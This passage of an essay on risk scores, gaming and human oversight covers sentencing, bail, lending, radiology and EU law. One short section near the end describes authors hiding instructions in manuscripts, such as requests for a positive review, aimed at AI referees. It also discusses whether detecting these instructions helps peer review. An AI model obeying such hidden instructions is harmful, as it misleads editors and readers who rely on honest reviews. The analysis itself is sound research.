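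Dawes notes that the weights could only affect which of eight bullets came out best. For every other bullet, some alternative was at least as good on both stopping power and harm, and better on one of them. But choosing equal weights was still a value judgment. The ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so counting both gave harm about twice the weight of stopping power.

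Critics of this approach object that nobody can completely separate facts from values. In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) reply that partial separation is enough. Values that all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, can stay mixed in with the facts. For example, the Denver experts had to decide what counts as a "serious" injury, but this does no harm if both sides would define it the same way.

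### Young defendants in Virginia

Criminal sentencing is harder to split this way, because the same fact can matter for both the prediction and the value judgment. A defendant's youth makes him more likely to commit another crime, and many people think it makes him less to blame for the last one.

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, it set out to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and from July 2002 courts across the state used a points score to help choose them. The score predicts whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years. The state's sentencing commission set the cutoff to select the 25 percent with the lowest risk, so the cutoff came from a quota rather than from weighing the harm of locking up people who wouldn't reoffend against the harm of releasing people who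 would. For people below the cutoff, judges receive a recommendation for an alternative such as probation, or a short jail term in place of prison, which they are free to refuse.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges considered the risk score but accepted only 44 percent of its recommendations for leniency. Sentences became about 10 percent longer for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted risk and 7 percent shorter for the fifth with the lowest. Neither the overall share of nonviolent offenders behind bars nor the average sentence length changed.

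There is no good evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if judges were now locking up riskier people in place of safer ones. The main estimate is a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years, and most of the alternative estimates cannot be distinguished from zero.

Part of the explanation is that judges were reluctant to lock up young people. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the score, while five or more prior incarcerations add only 9. Yet among defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, judges were 6 or 7 percentage points more likely to keep those under 23 out of jail or prison than older ones. That difference is large for defendants above the cutoff, since judges were lenient with only 16 percent of them overall.

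After the score was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants', and their sentences grew by 12 percent. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had followed every recommendation, these increases would have been 15 percentage points and about 45 percent (or 53 percent, according to the paper's introduction).

A judge can agree completely with the forecast and still be more lenient with a 20-year-old than with a 40-year-old. Suppose she thinks a needless prison term for the 40-year-old is as bad as a new crime that prison would have prevented. She will then imprison him only if his risk of reoffending is above 50 percent. If she thinks a needless term for the 20-year-old is twice as bad as such a crime, her threshold for him is 67 percent. When both have a 60 percent risk, she will imprison the older man and release the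 younger one, and a researcher who looks only at reoffending will count the release as a mistake.

Some of the leniency could still be a mistake if judges don't realize how often young people reoffend. But they could see the score, and every American state has a separate justice system for children, so going easier on the young is hardly an oversight. Stevenson and Doleac also built a second risk model from the defendants' records and found that it did not predict when judges would depart from the score. This is some evidence that judges weren't correcting the score's errors, though a model built from records can't account for what a judge learned in the courtroom. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) describes the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". It also finds that following the score strictly would have reduced incarceration overall.

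The judges' values are probably not the whole explanation. Even the researchers' best model explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended, so judges who followed the algorithm might not have reduced crime by much either.

Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier researchers, including those who did the New York bail study, mistook some of this leniency for bad prediction. They may be right about New York. But this leniency can't be the main reason judges did worse than the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, because most judges there did worse even when the researchers compared defendants within the same age group.

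Whether judges should weigh blame against risk depends on what punishment is for. *Risk assessment in criminal sentencing* (2016) distinguishes theories of sentencing that rely on predictions of risk from those that rule them out. Most approaches to risk scores in sentencing follow a compromise by the legal scholar Norval Morris, called limiting retributivism (Garrett, 2019). What an offender deserves sets a maximum sentence, and the judge may consider his risk only within that limit. If a theft deserves at most two years, a high score could justify two years instead of one, but never three. If the thief's youth means that he deserves at most one year, his high risk can't justify a second.

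### Information that doesn't change the decision

The threshold also determines when a person's private information is useful, because Shah and colleagues count it as useful only if it would change what someone does.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 30 percent chance of having a disease, and a radiologist is about to look at the X-ray. Half the time she will say the disease is present, which raises the chance to 45 percent, and half the time she will say it is absent, which lowers it to 15 percent.

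If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for treatment is 50 percent. The hospital won't treat the patient whatever the radiologist says, so asking her is pointless. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 20 percent. The hospital would then treat based on the model alone, but a "no" from the radiologist takes the patient below the threshold. Counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 4, the expected loss for a patient with a 15 percent chance is 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 with treatment and 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 without it. Her "no" therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.25, and since she says no half the time, asking her reduces it by an average of 0.125 per patient.

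Shah and colleagues prove that, for any decision with a fixed list of options, averaging the savings over the possible answers in this way gives the exact value of asking.

In their experiment with five radiologists and 500 chest X-rays, the majority opinion of the other four radiologists served as the right answer for each one. The researchers then changed nothing except the costs:

| Costs | Threshold | Radiologist-condition pairs in which asking had any value | Strongest disagreements in which asking had no value |
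| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both errors equally bad | 50% | 25 of 25 | 11% |
| A miss five times as bad | 17% | 25 of 25 | 28% |
| A false alarm five times as bad | 83% | 7 of 25 | 97% |

The last column covers the 10 percent of X-rays on which the radiologist and the model disagreed most. A hospital might well send those to a radiologist. If it worried mainly about false alarms, nearly all of that work would be wasted, because the model rarely gave a probability near the 83 percent threshold and the radiologist's answer could seldom move a probability across it.

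When both kinds of error were weighted equally, the radiologists' opinions tended to be worth most on the X-rays where they improved the forecast most, with an average correlation of 0.48. With the other two weightings, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.05 and −0.11). So a hospital can't tell from accuracy alone where it needs its radiologists.

Misjudging how bad each type of error is can also reduce the benefit of human review. In one test, a miss was five times as bad as a false alarm, but the researchers chose which X-rays a radiologist would review as if the two were equally bad. When up to a fifth of the X-rays could be reviewed, they picked none of the ones they would have picked using the correct ratio. At a fifth, this lost about a third of the benefit of having a radiologist.

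These results depend on good estimates of how much each radiologist's answer should change the probability, which a hospital with few past cases may not have. More accurate models may also leave people less to do. When Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis with highly accurate classifiers of everyday photographs, at least 94 percent of the strongest disagreements made no difference under any of the three sets of costs.

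The method also assumes that the person's information changes only the probability, so it doesn't count information that should change the threshold. Suppose a doctor learns that a patient is terrified of surgery. A false alarm would be worse for him than for most people, so his threshold should be higher, even though he is no more or less likely to be ill.

### One threshold for everyone

If the remaining question is how bad each error is, a judge doesn't need to answer it anew in every case. A legislature or sentencing commission could debate that question, publish a risk threshold and apply it to everyone. It could also publish a higher threshold for defendants under 23. Age could then stay in the forecast, where it improves accuracy, and anyone could look up how much extra risk the state accepts in order to be lenient with young defendants.

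When judges choose their own thresholds, they bring back the inconsistency that a formula removes. If one judge jails defendants whose risk is above 20 percent and another jails those above 40 percent, a defendant with a 30 percent risk goes to jail or goes home depending on who hears his case. Garrett and Monahan report in *Judging Risk* that Virginia judges' use of risk scores was "highly variable". In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, about half the judges said they always or almost always considered the score, while 38 percent relied mainly on their own experience.

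A judge's private threshold may also reflect the judge's own interests. Many of the judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said they would suffer more for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. A separate Virginia score for sex offenders may have eased this pressure. The state designed it only to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, but after it was introduced, people convicted of rape received sentences about 24 percent shorter on average. The researchers favor the explanation that judges could point to a low score to defend a lenient sentence if the person reoffended.

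Discretion can also benefit people who have no greater claim to mercy. Among nonviolent defendants above the cutoff, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to be lenient with black defendants than with white defendants who had the same score and recommended sentence. In the courts where the score had the most influence, black defendants' sentences grew by about 17 percent relative to white defendants' after it was introduced. Part of that increase came from black defendants' higher scores, and part from judges treating black and white defendants with the same score differently. A legislature could hardly adopt a higher threshold for white defendants openly, as it could for young ones.

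Dawes also argues that making exceptions can be unfair to people whom nobody looks at closely. If a university admits an applicant with a low score because of some special talent, it has to reject someone with a higher score, who might have turned out to have an equally impressive talent if anyone had looked. The same is true when a judge gives the last place in a treatment program to the defendant whose story moved her.

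### What a threshold leaves out

The best reply is that nobody can list every relevant consideration in advance. A defendant may be the only person looking after a disabled brother, or a prison term may fall in the last months of his mother's life. Stevenson and Doleac mention effects on families and mercy among the reasons a judge might depart from the score. These cases resemble Meehl's broken leg, except that the new fact changes how much harm the decision would do and does not change the risk.

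They also call for the same caution. Almost every defendant has a family, and a judge who finds an exception in every second case has replaced the public threshold with her own. A court can reduce this danger by asking for a written reason for each exception. Virginia requires one when a judge departs from the guidelines, but a judge who refused a recommendation for leniency and gave an ordinary sentence was still following the guidelines. The commission may therefore have no record of why judges made most of these refusals.

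A second reply is that the score may predict the wrong thing. According to *Punishing Risk* (2018), the makers of risk tools warn that they did not design them to determine the length of a sentence. Virginia's score predicts a new felony conviction, and it counts the felony theft of a bicycle the same as an armed robbery. It also doesn't estimate how much crime a longer sentence would prevent, which a judge needs to know when choosing a sentence. Two people may each have a 60 percent risk of reoffending, but they need different sentences if drug treatment would halve that risk for one and not change it for the other.

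Applying a public threshold to a badly chosen outcome repeats the same error in every case. The choice of outcome also mixes facts and values, and Mazur's argument doesn't justify mixing them here, because the two sides disagree about what an arrest or a conviction record shows. Stevenson and Doleac note that such records are likely to reflect how police and prosecutors treat different races as much as how people behave.

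This is a strong argument for having people question the score, but a weaker one for letting each judge correct it as she sees fit. A judge can correct the score only in her own cases, and another judge may correct it differently. The commission can change the predicted outcome, the inputs or the threshold for everyone at once. It needs evidence from judges of where the rule goes wrong, and departures that many judges make in the same direction, like the leniency toward the young, are good evidence. Judges had also been more lenient with unemployed defendants than with employed ones who had the same score. In 2013, the commission removed employment and marital status from the score, and Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that sentences, racial disparities or reoffending changed.

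## Does human discretion protect against people gaming a fixed score?

Virginia's risk score relied mostly on facts a defendant can't change, such as his age and his past. Employment was an exception, because a man awaiting sentencing could ask his cousin to say he worked in her shop. Once people know a score decides what happens to them, they have a reason to change whatever it counts. A score that predicted well in past data can then fail, even if nothing else has changed.

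Kentucky's points table, for example, counts an unverified address against a defendant. Suppose that 100 defendants have a verified address and 100 don't. The court publishes the table, and some of the second group get a relative to sign a form saying that they live with her. What happens to the prediction depends on who gets the form and whether anything changes besides the paperwork:

| | Verified address: missed court | No verified address: missed court |
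| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the court publishes the table | 10 of 100 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| 60 people get a form signed, and nothing else changes | 28 of 160 (18%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All 100 get a form signed, and nothing else changes | 40 of 200 (20%) | Nobody left |
| 60 people really move in with a relative and become more reliable | 16 of 160 (10%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Only the 60 more reliable people find someone to sign | 22 of 160 (14%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

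A defendant who gets a form signed to verify a new address without moving there is gaming the score. *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020) describes gaming as activity that affects the decision without truly changing a person's qualifications. If he moves in with a relative who opens the court's letters and drives him to the hearing, that is a real improvement. The court should welcome it, since 28 people now miss court instead of 40. To tell gaming from improvement, the court can check whether people with newly verified addresses miss court as rarely as people who had a verified address all along.

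Gaming can even make a score more accurate, as in the last row. If only reliable people have relatives who will vouch for them, the form provides evidence of reliability that the address didn't.

### Why a score should sometimes count for less

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury chooses a rule for sorting people. Contestant learns the rule and changes his data if a better result is worth the money or effort required.

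Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a credit score of at least 600, and applicants are willing to pay for tricks that add up to 20 points. With a cutoff of 600, anyone with a real score of at least 580 can get a loan. The bank can exclude those below 600 by raising the cutoff to 620, but then an applicant with a real score of 610, who could have qualified without tricks, needs them too. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls such costs to qualified applicants the social burden, and notes that even creditworthy people routinely open credit lines just to raise their scores.

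Hardt and colleagues found efficient algorithms that get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error for one natural family of costs. They also proved that even finding an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard for costs in general, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

Raising the cutoff works neatly here because every applicant can add the same 20 points. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study people who differ in how well they can game. In the simplest version of their model, the data that a bank sees about an applicant are

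x = η + β × γ.

Here η is the value x would have if nobody had a reason to game, γ is the applicant's gaming ability, and β is the weight the bank gives to x when it decides. A larger weight makes gaming more rewarding, which increases skilled gamers' advantage over everyone else.

The bank wants its decision, β × x, to be as close as possible to η. Suppose that η and γ are unrelated, that both average zero, and that their variances are 1 and 0.875. The mean squared error is then (1 − β)² + 0.875 × β⁴. These variances roughly reproduce the weights that Frankel and Kartik use to illustrate their result:

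| Weight on the data | How the bank arrives at it | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Regression on old data, before anyone games | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | Refitting the regression until it stops changing | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | Choosing the weight in advance and keeping it | 0.27 |
| 0 | Ignoring the data | 1.00 |

If the bank keeps refitting, the weight falls from 1 to 0.53, rises to 0.80, and eventually settles at 0.7. A weight of 0.6 is better because it discourages some of the gaming. But once the bank adopts it, the data become more trustworthy, and a new regression would give a weight of 0.76. If the bank switches to that weight, applicants will expect it to do the same again and go back to gaming. To get the benefit, the bank has to commit to 0.6, even though it could then use more of the information in the data.

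Human discretion makes it hard to underuse credit scores deliberately, because a loan officer who is free to make the best decision on each file has good reason to give the score more weight. Competition has the same effect. A bank that underuses scores will lose money to its rivals, so Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government might have to intervene.

### Officials who changed the answers in Colombia

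In the 1990s, Colombia began using a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100 to decide who got subsidized health insurance. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighborhoods and asked about housing, utilities, schooling and income. A computer program turned the answers into a score, and urban families with 47 or less qualified. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the results.

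*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the number of people dropped sharply just above a score of 47, and the drop grew over the years. National household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed no such drop.

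Camacho and Conover also looked for groups of families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical. They found about 415,000 people with suspicious records, 97 percent of whom scored below the cutoff, compared with only half of respondents in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They came from different neighborhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Their records also listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person.

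That looks like the work of officials rather than of poor families copying from each other. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which fits the theory that politicians were buying votes with insurance. There was weaker evidence that the drop was smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organizations. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an estimate that the manipulation was equivalent to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

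Households also gamed the system. Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012) found that close to a fifth of the people with subsidized insurance weren't eligible and got in by answering strategically, and that better-off households benefited more. So gaming did not simply correct a rule that was too harsh on the poor.

People at every stage of Colombia's system could have noticed something wrong, but some of them were cheating. An honest official who reviewed a single form might not have helped much either, since each of the 45,000 forms may have looked plausible by itself. Anyone who sorted the database by date and score would have seen the problem immediately. Audits by someone who doesn't report to the mayor can catch gaming that a case-by-case reviewer would miss, because they compare many cases.

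### Paying people to act rich in Kenya

Some lenders in Kenya set credit limits based on how applicants use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built an app that imitates these lenders and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners. In some weeks, the app paid participants to change a single habit, such as how many texts they sent, so that the researchers could measure how easily people changed each habit. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during working hours.

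In later weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants whose phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner. High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, so a standard regression method added 0.63 cents for each call and deducted 0.40 cents for each text. The researchers' method accounts for how easily people can change each habit. It kept most of the reward for calls, at 0.54 cents each, but cut the deduction for each text to 0.11 cents and introduced a separate deduction of 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening.

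Some participants saw the exact formula and others only the goal. Across all the traits that the app tried to guess, the typical gap between what it paid people and what they should have received was:

| Formula | Secret | Published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Designed to resist gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard formula increased the error by 23 percent. Switching to the robust formula and publishing that one increased it by only 9 percent. Participants who didn't know the formula tended to guess wrong about what high earners do. They made fewer calls and sent more texts, though these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

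The experiment is the best evidence so far that a published score can withstand some gaming without a human reviewer. But all the formulas predicted income poorly, since phone habits explained only about 3 percent of its variation. For the high-earner challenge alone, the difference between the two published formulas could also be due to chance. The formulas also used at most three habits, far fewer than a real lender would.

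People's judgment did help in designing the formula. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would change each habit if someone paid them. Their guesses correlated only loosely with the measured costs (0.30). Even so, figures in the study's 2026 online appendix imply that a formula based on these guesses would have achieved about four fifths of the possible improvement in predicting income, but none in predicting intelligence. Asking a few loan officers just once which facts are easiest to fake could be a cheap way to improve a score.

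### Lenders who stopped asking questions

A score can also stop predicting well even when nobody fakes the data. During the American subprime mortgage boom, lenders increasingly bundled their loans and sold them to investors, a practice called securitization. The investors saw hard information, meaning facts that are easy to write down and report, such as the size of the loan compared with the value of the house. They didn't see the soft information that lenders pick up by talking to borrowers. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives the examples of how secure a borrower's job is and whether big expenses are coming up. Lenders who planned to sell a loan had little reason to ask about these things, because the investors wouldn't see the answers.

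Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006. Lenders came to set interest rates using only the facts they reported to investors. According to the working-paper version, the interest rate then became a worse predictor of default. A statistical model fitted to years with little securitization predicted too few defaults in later years among borrowers for whom soft information mattered more.

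Suppose 100 applicants have identical credit scores, but 20 are about to lose their jobs. Half of these 20 would default, compared with 4 of the other 80. A lender who asks about work turns the 20 away, so a model trained on the approved loans predicts that 5 percent of people with this score will default. When lenders stop asking and approve everyone, 14 percent default, but the model still predicts 5 percent.

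The subprime market had other problems, including falling house prices, but those alone wouldn't explain why the model failed in this pattern. The best argument for human judgment in the lending research is that the score seemed accurate partly because people had screened the borrowers before the data reached the model. A bank could make the same mistake if it tests a score on loans its officers approved, finds that it works well, and then dismisses the officers.

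### Loan officers at the cutoff

Whether loan officers use their judgment well seems to depend a lot on what they gain by doing so. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) studied Chinese banks that gave individual loan officers more authority in 2002 and 2003. Afterwards, the banks' internal risk ratings became better at predicting loan outcomes. The added authority apparently gave officers more reason to find out about their borrowers, though China was also opening its economy at the time, which could have changed lending in other ways.

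In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) analyzed an experiment in which a different incentive had the opposite effect. A lender switched loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on how much they lent. The officers made 31 percent more loans, the loans were 15 percent larger, and the default rate rose by 28 percent.

If a bank responds by taking the decision away from its officers and lending by formula, the officers may still manipulate what goes into the formula. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) examined almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications at a bank where a formula rated applicants using only hard information. They found that officers whose pay depended on volume manipulated the ratings. If an applicant fell short of the cutoff, an officer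 could change an input and run the formula again. For example, an officer might enter monthly expenses of $900, see the application fail, and find that it passes with $800.

In an earlier version of the study, Berg and colleagues report that officers made more of these repeated attempts to get loans over the cutoff, and that loans with more attempts were more likely to default. The bank had taken the loan decision away from officers but still left them discretion over the data. It could add the number of attempts to the formula or send applications with many attempts to an auditor. But once officers learned this, they might work out the numbers on paper before entering them.

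### What a person adds to the other remedies

Human discretion makes a rule harder to predict, and Björkegren and colleagues point out that people who dislike risk will put less effort into gaming if they aren't sure it will work. But a lottery can also create uncertainty. Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg (2019), who argue that making some decisions at random can improve accuracy and reduce the resources people put into gaming. A bank that wants only unpredictability from its loan officers can get it from a random number generator, without the risk of bribery.

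A better reason to involve people is that they can collect facts that are hard to fake. Björkegren and colleagues describe an Indonesian census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people underreported owning one by 16 percent, presumably to look poorer. An interviewer who steps into the living room can see the television and record it for the formula to use, without needing any say over who gets benefits. If she had the final say, families could try to win her over instead.

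Technical remedies also have weaknesses. Retraining the score on new data is slow and can fail even when people respond predictably. In one of the 2020 simulations, a designer who kept retraining on all past data had to publish over a thousand rules before getting close to the best one. A designer who used only the latest data alternated between two bad rules. Retraining worked better in simulations based on the Kenyan data, where accuracy came close to the robust formula's after about four rounds but fell with further retraining.

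Dropping every fact that is easy to fake also discards useful information. In Kenya, a phone's average battery level was one of the better predictors but also one of the easiest to change. Keeping the formula secret works only until someone leaks it, and in Colombia secrecy didn't keep politics out of the process even before the leak. Municipalities conducted unusually many interviews just before local elections, when many people still believed that an interview was enough to qualify.

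A score designed to resist gaming must be based on current estimates of how hard each fact is to fake, and AI is changing that difficulty quickly. A polished cover letter that once took an applicant an evening now takes a few seconds, so it is weaker evidence of effort or writing ability. By Frankel and Kartik's reasoning, an employer should give it less weight. Having a person read the letters doesn't solve the problem, because she reads the same polished text that the software scores. Asking applicants to write something in the office would help more, whether a person or software grades it.

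People have an advantage over AI systems against one new trick, hiding instructions in a manuscript, because a human reader wouldn't obey them. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* considers authors who hide such instructions, for example a request for a positive review, in case the referee gives the manuscript to an AI system. In this theoretical model, AI reviews take so little effort that referees may delegate all their reviewing, and if the AI reviews are also poor, the peer review system collapses.

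The possibility of cheating can help in that situation. If software detects hidden instructions often but not always, only researchers with weak papers risk using them. A detected instruction is then a sign of a weak paper, and referees go back to reading some papers themselves. This result requires detection to be neither too good nor too bad, and no field data yet show whether referees behave this way. A journal could also remove any text that a human reader can't see, but that wouldn't stop an author from having an AI rewrite a weak paper until an AI referee rates it highly, and a human referee might rate that version highly too.

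## Does a human judgment keep anyone accountable?

When an AI referee rejects a paper, its author may want more than an accurate verdict. She may want to know the reasons, to see someone penalized if the review was careless, and to have a way to contest the verdict. Defendants and loan applicants want the same things, and people call all three "accountability".

A person's signature on the final decision seems to provide an explanation, someone to penalize, and a way to correct mistakes, but none of these strictly needs it. Kentucky's points table shows how a score of 7 was reached more precisely than most judges could explain a hunch. A regulator can fine a bank for a refusal that no employee signed. If the bank confuses an applicant with somebody else, she needs an employee who can correct the mistake afterwards, but nobody has to have read her file the first time.

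### Reasons given after the fact

Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the risk program that Dressel and Farid later compared with web workers. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

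Loomis appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS treats its formula as a trade secret. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices upheld the sentence. They pointed out that the report listed 21 questions with his answers, including 12 earlier arrests, and that he could have corrected any mistakes. But he couldn't see how COMPAS weighed the answers, and neither could the justices. One of them, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. (The court had also turned down a brief from the company.)

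The Wisconsin Supreme Court lets judges consider a score, but they must not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as decisive when judging whether an offender can safely live in the community. These limits are hard to apply, because the court also lets judges treat a low score as one reason to keep someone out of prison. Judges must also explain which other factors "independently support" the sentence.

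To decide "independently", the judge only has to name grounds other than the score. He can see the score first, and his grounds may overlap with it. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which the judge in this case also listed as a separate reason. He may have counted the same arrests twice, much as Agarwal's radiologists did with the same shadow.

At a later hearing, the judge said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same". He may well be right, but nobody can check, and he may not know himself. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which people gave more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasized without noticing.

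Green also sees a contradiction in the ruling. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no point in showing a judge a score that may only confirm the sentence he would have given anyway. This is a good objection about prison terms, but it is weaker for conditions of supervision, such as drug testing, which the court openly allows scores to influence.

Requiring a judge to give reasons ensures that he will state some, but not that they are the ones that led to his decision. A published formula avoids this problem because anyone can recalculate the score. The score doesn't show why the state chose that formula or that cutoff, so a person still has to explain those choices.

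### Somebody to complain to

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which facts it used and how much each one counted. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

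Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorizes or the person has agreed to. Even then, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human step in.

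If SCHUFA, the German credit agency, only advises and the lender decides, a loan applicant like OQ can't get an explanation from either. SCHUFA has made no decision that it must explain, and the lender generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the first time the CJEU had interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions.

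Under the ruling, national law can still authorize credit scores if it includes suitable safeguards. But the company that knows the formula has the duty to explain, even when a bank employee signs the refusal.

One weakness is that the test depends on how closely lenders follow the score. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An officer may rarely override a very accurate score because she rarely has relevant information that it leaves out. She then looks like less of a safeguard than an officer who overrides one score in ten at random. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with risk tools such as COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases.

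For someone like OQ, a human reviewer matters most after the refusal. She needs access to the data and the authority to change the outcome. Her own forecast from the same file will usually be worse than the score, so she can do more good by looking for wrong entries and asking the applicant what the file leaves out. Writing down what she finds before she looks at the score may help keep her from dismissing a good explanation because the score is bad. A bank would have to do this only for applicants who object, which is much cheaper than having an officer judge every application.

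### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, for uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of December 2, 2027, for these uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

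Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to form a judgment before seeing the system's output. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But both start from the match, so both could defer to it. EU or national law can also exempt police and border officials from this check as disproportionate.

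The duty to keep people aware of automation bias may not achieve much either. Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and instructions to verify the system's answers. It is also unclear who would be at fault if an overseer agreed with everything. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that the law divides responsibility asymmetrically between the companies that supply AI systems and the organizations that use them.

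### Who takes the blame

The threat of blame is supposed to make officials careful, but it can also make them decide badly. People can see when a released defendant commits a crime but not when a defendant was detained needlessly, so a judge who wants to avoid blame will jail too many people.

Kentucky accidentally tested how judges decide when someone else shares the blame. Judges there could already hear a defendant's risk level before a June 2011 law added a recommendation of release without money bail. The law gave them no new information about risk, so if they cared only about the prediction, their decisions should not have changed. Albright examined about 131,000 cases from just before and after the change.

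The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose from 31 percent to about 46 percent. The share did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

The recommendation doesn't explain all of this increase, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright therefore compared defendants just below the cutoff, who had 13 points, with those just above it, who had 14. Before the law, defendants just below the cutoff were an estimated 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, partly because of their milder label and partly because they had fewer past felony convictions. After the law, they were 12.7 percentage points more likely. The gap grew by 6.2 percentage points, which is about 40 percent of the 16 percent rate of release without money bail among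 defendants with 14 points.

Albright also estimated that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases before the law. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions near the cutoff by 30 to 40 percent. (Albright put the figure at 50 percent in a 2024 version of the study.) Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, which supports this finding because any judge could see without the label that they were low-risk.

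This is strong evidence that recommendations affect judges in some way other than by informing them. Albright's explanation is that they protect judges from blame, because a judge can say she followed the legislature's advice if a defendant she released commits a crime. But the study didn't measure blame or ask judges about it, and the only direct support is anecdotal. For example, some New York judges said in court that the law had forced them to release people. Kentucky's judges may instead have accepted that the legislature had the right to decide how much risk to tolerate. They may also have disliked having to give a reason for refusing, though a few words to a court officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

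If Albright is right, weakening the threat of personal blame made judges more lenient. That may have been an improvement, since judges had risked blame for only one kind of mistake. But in the 2024 version, Albright found that the recommendation helped black defendants less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in places with more black defendants responded to it less. Those judges may have felt that it gave them less political cover.

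Blame can also move in the other direction, from a system to the person nearest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of its operator.

Elish describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

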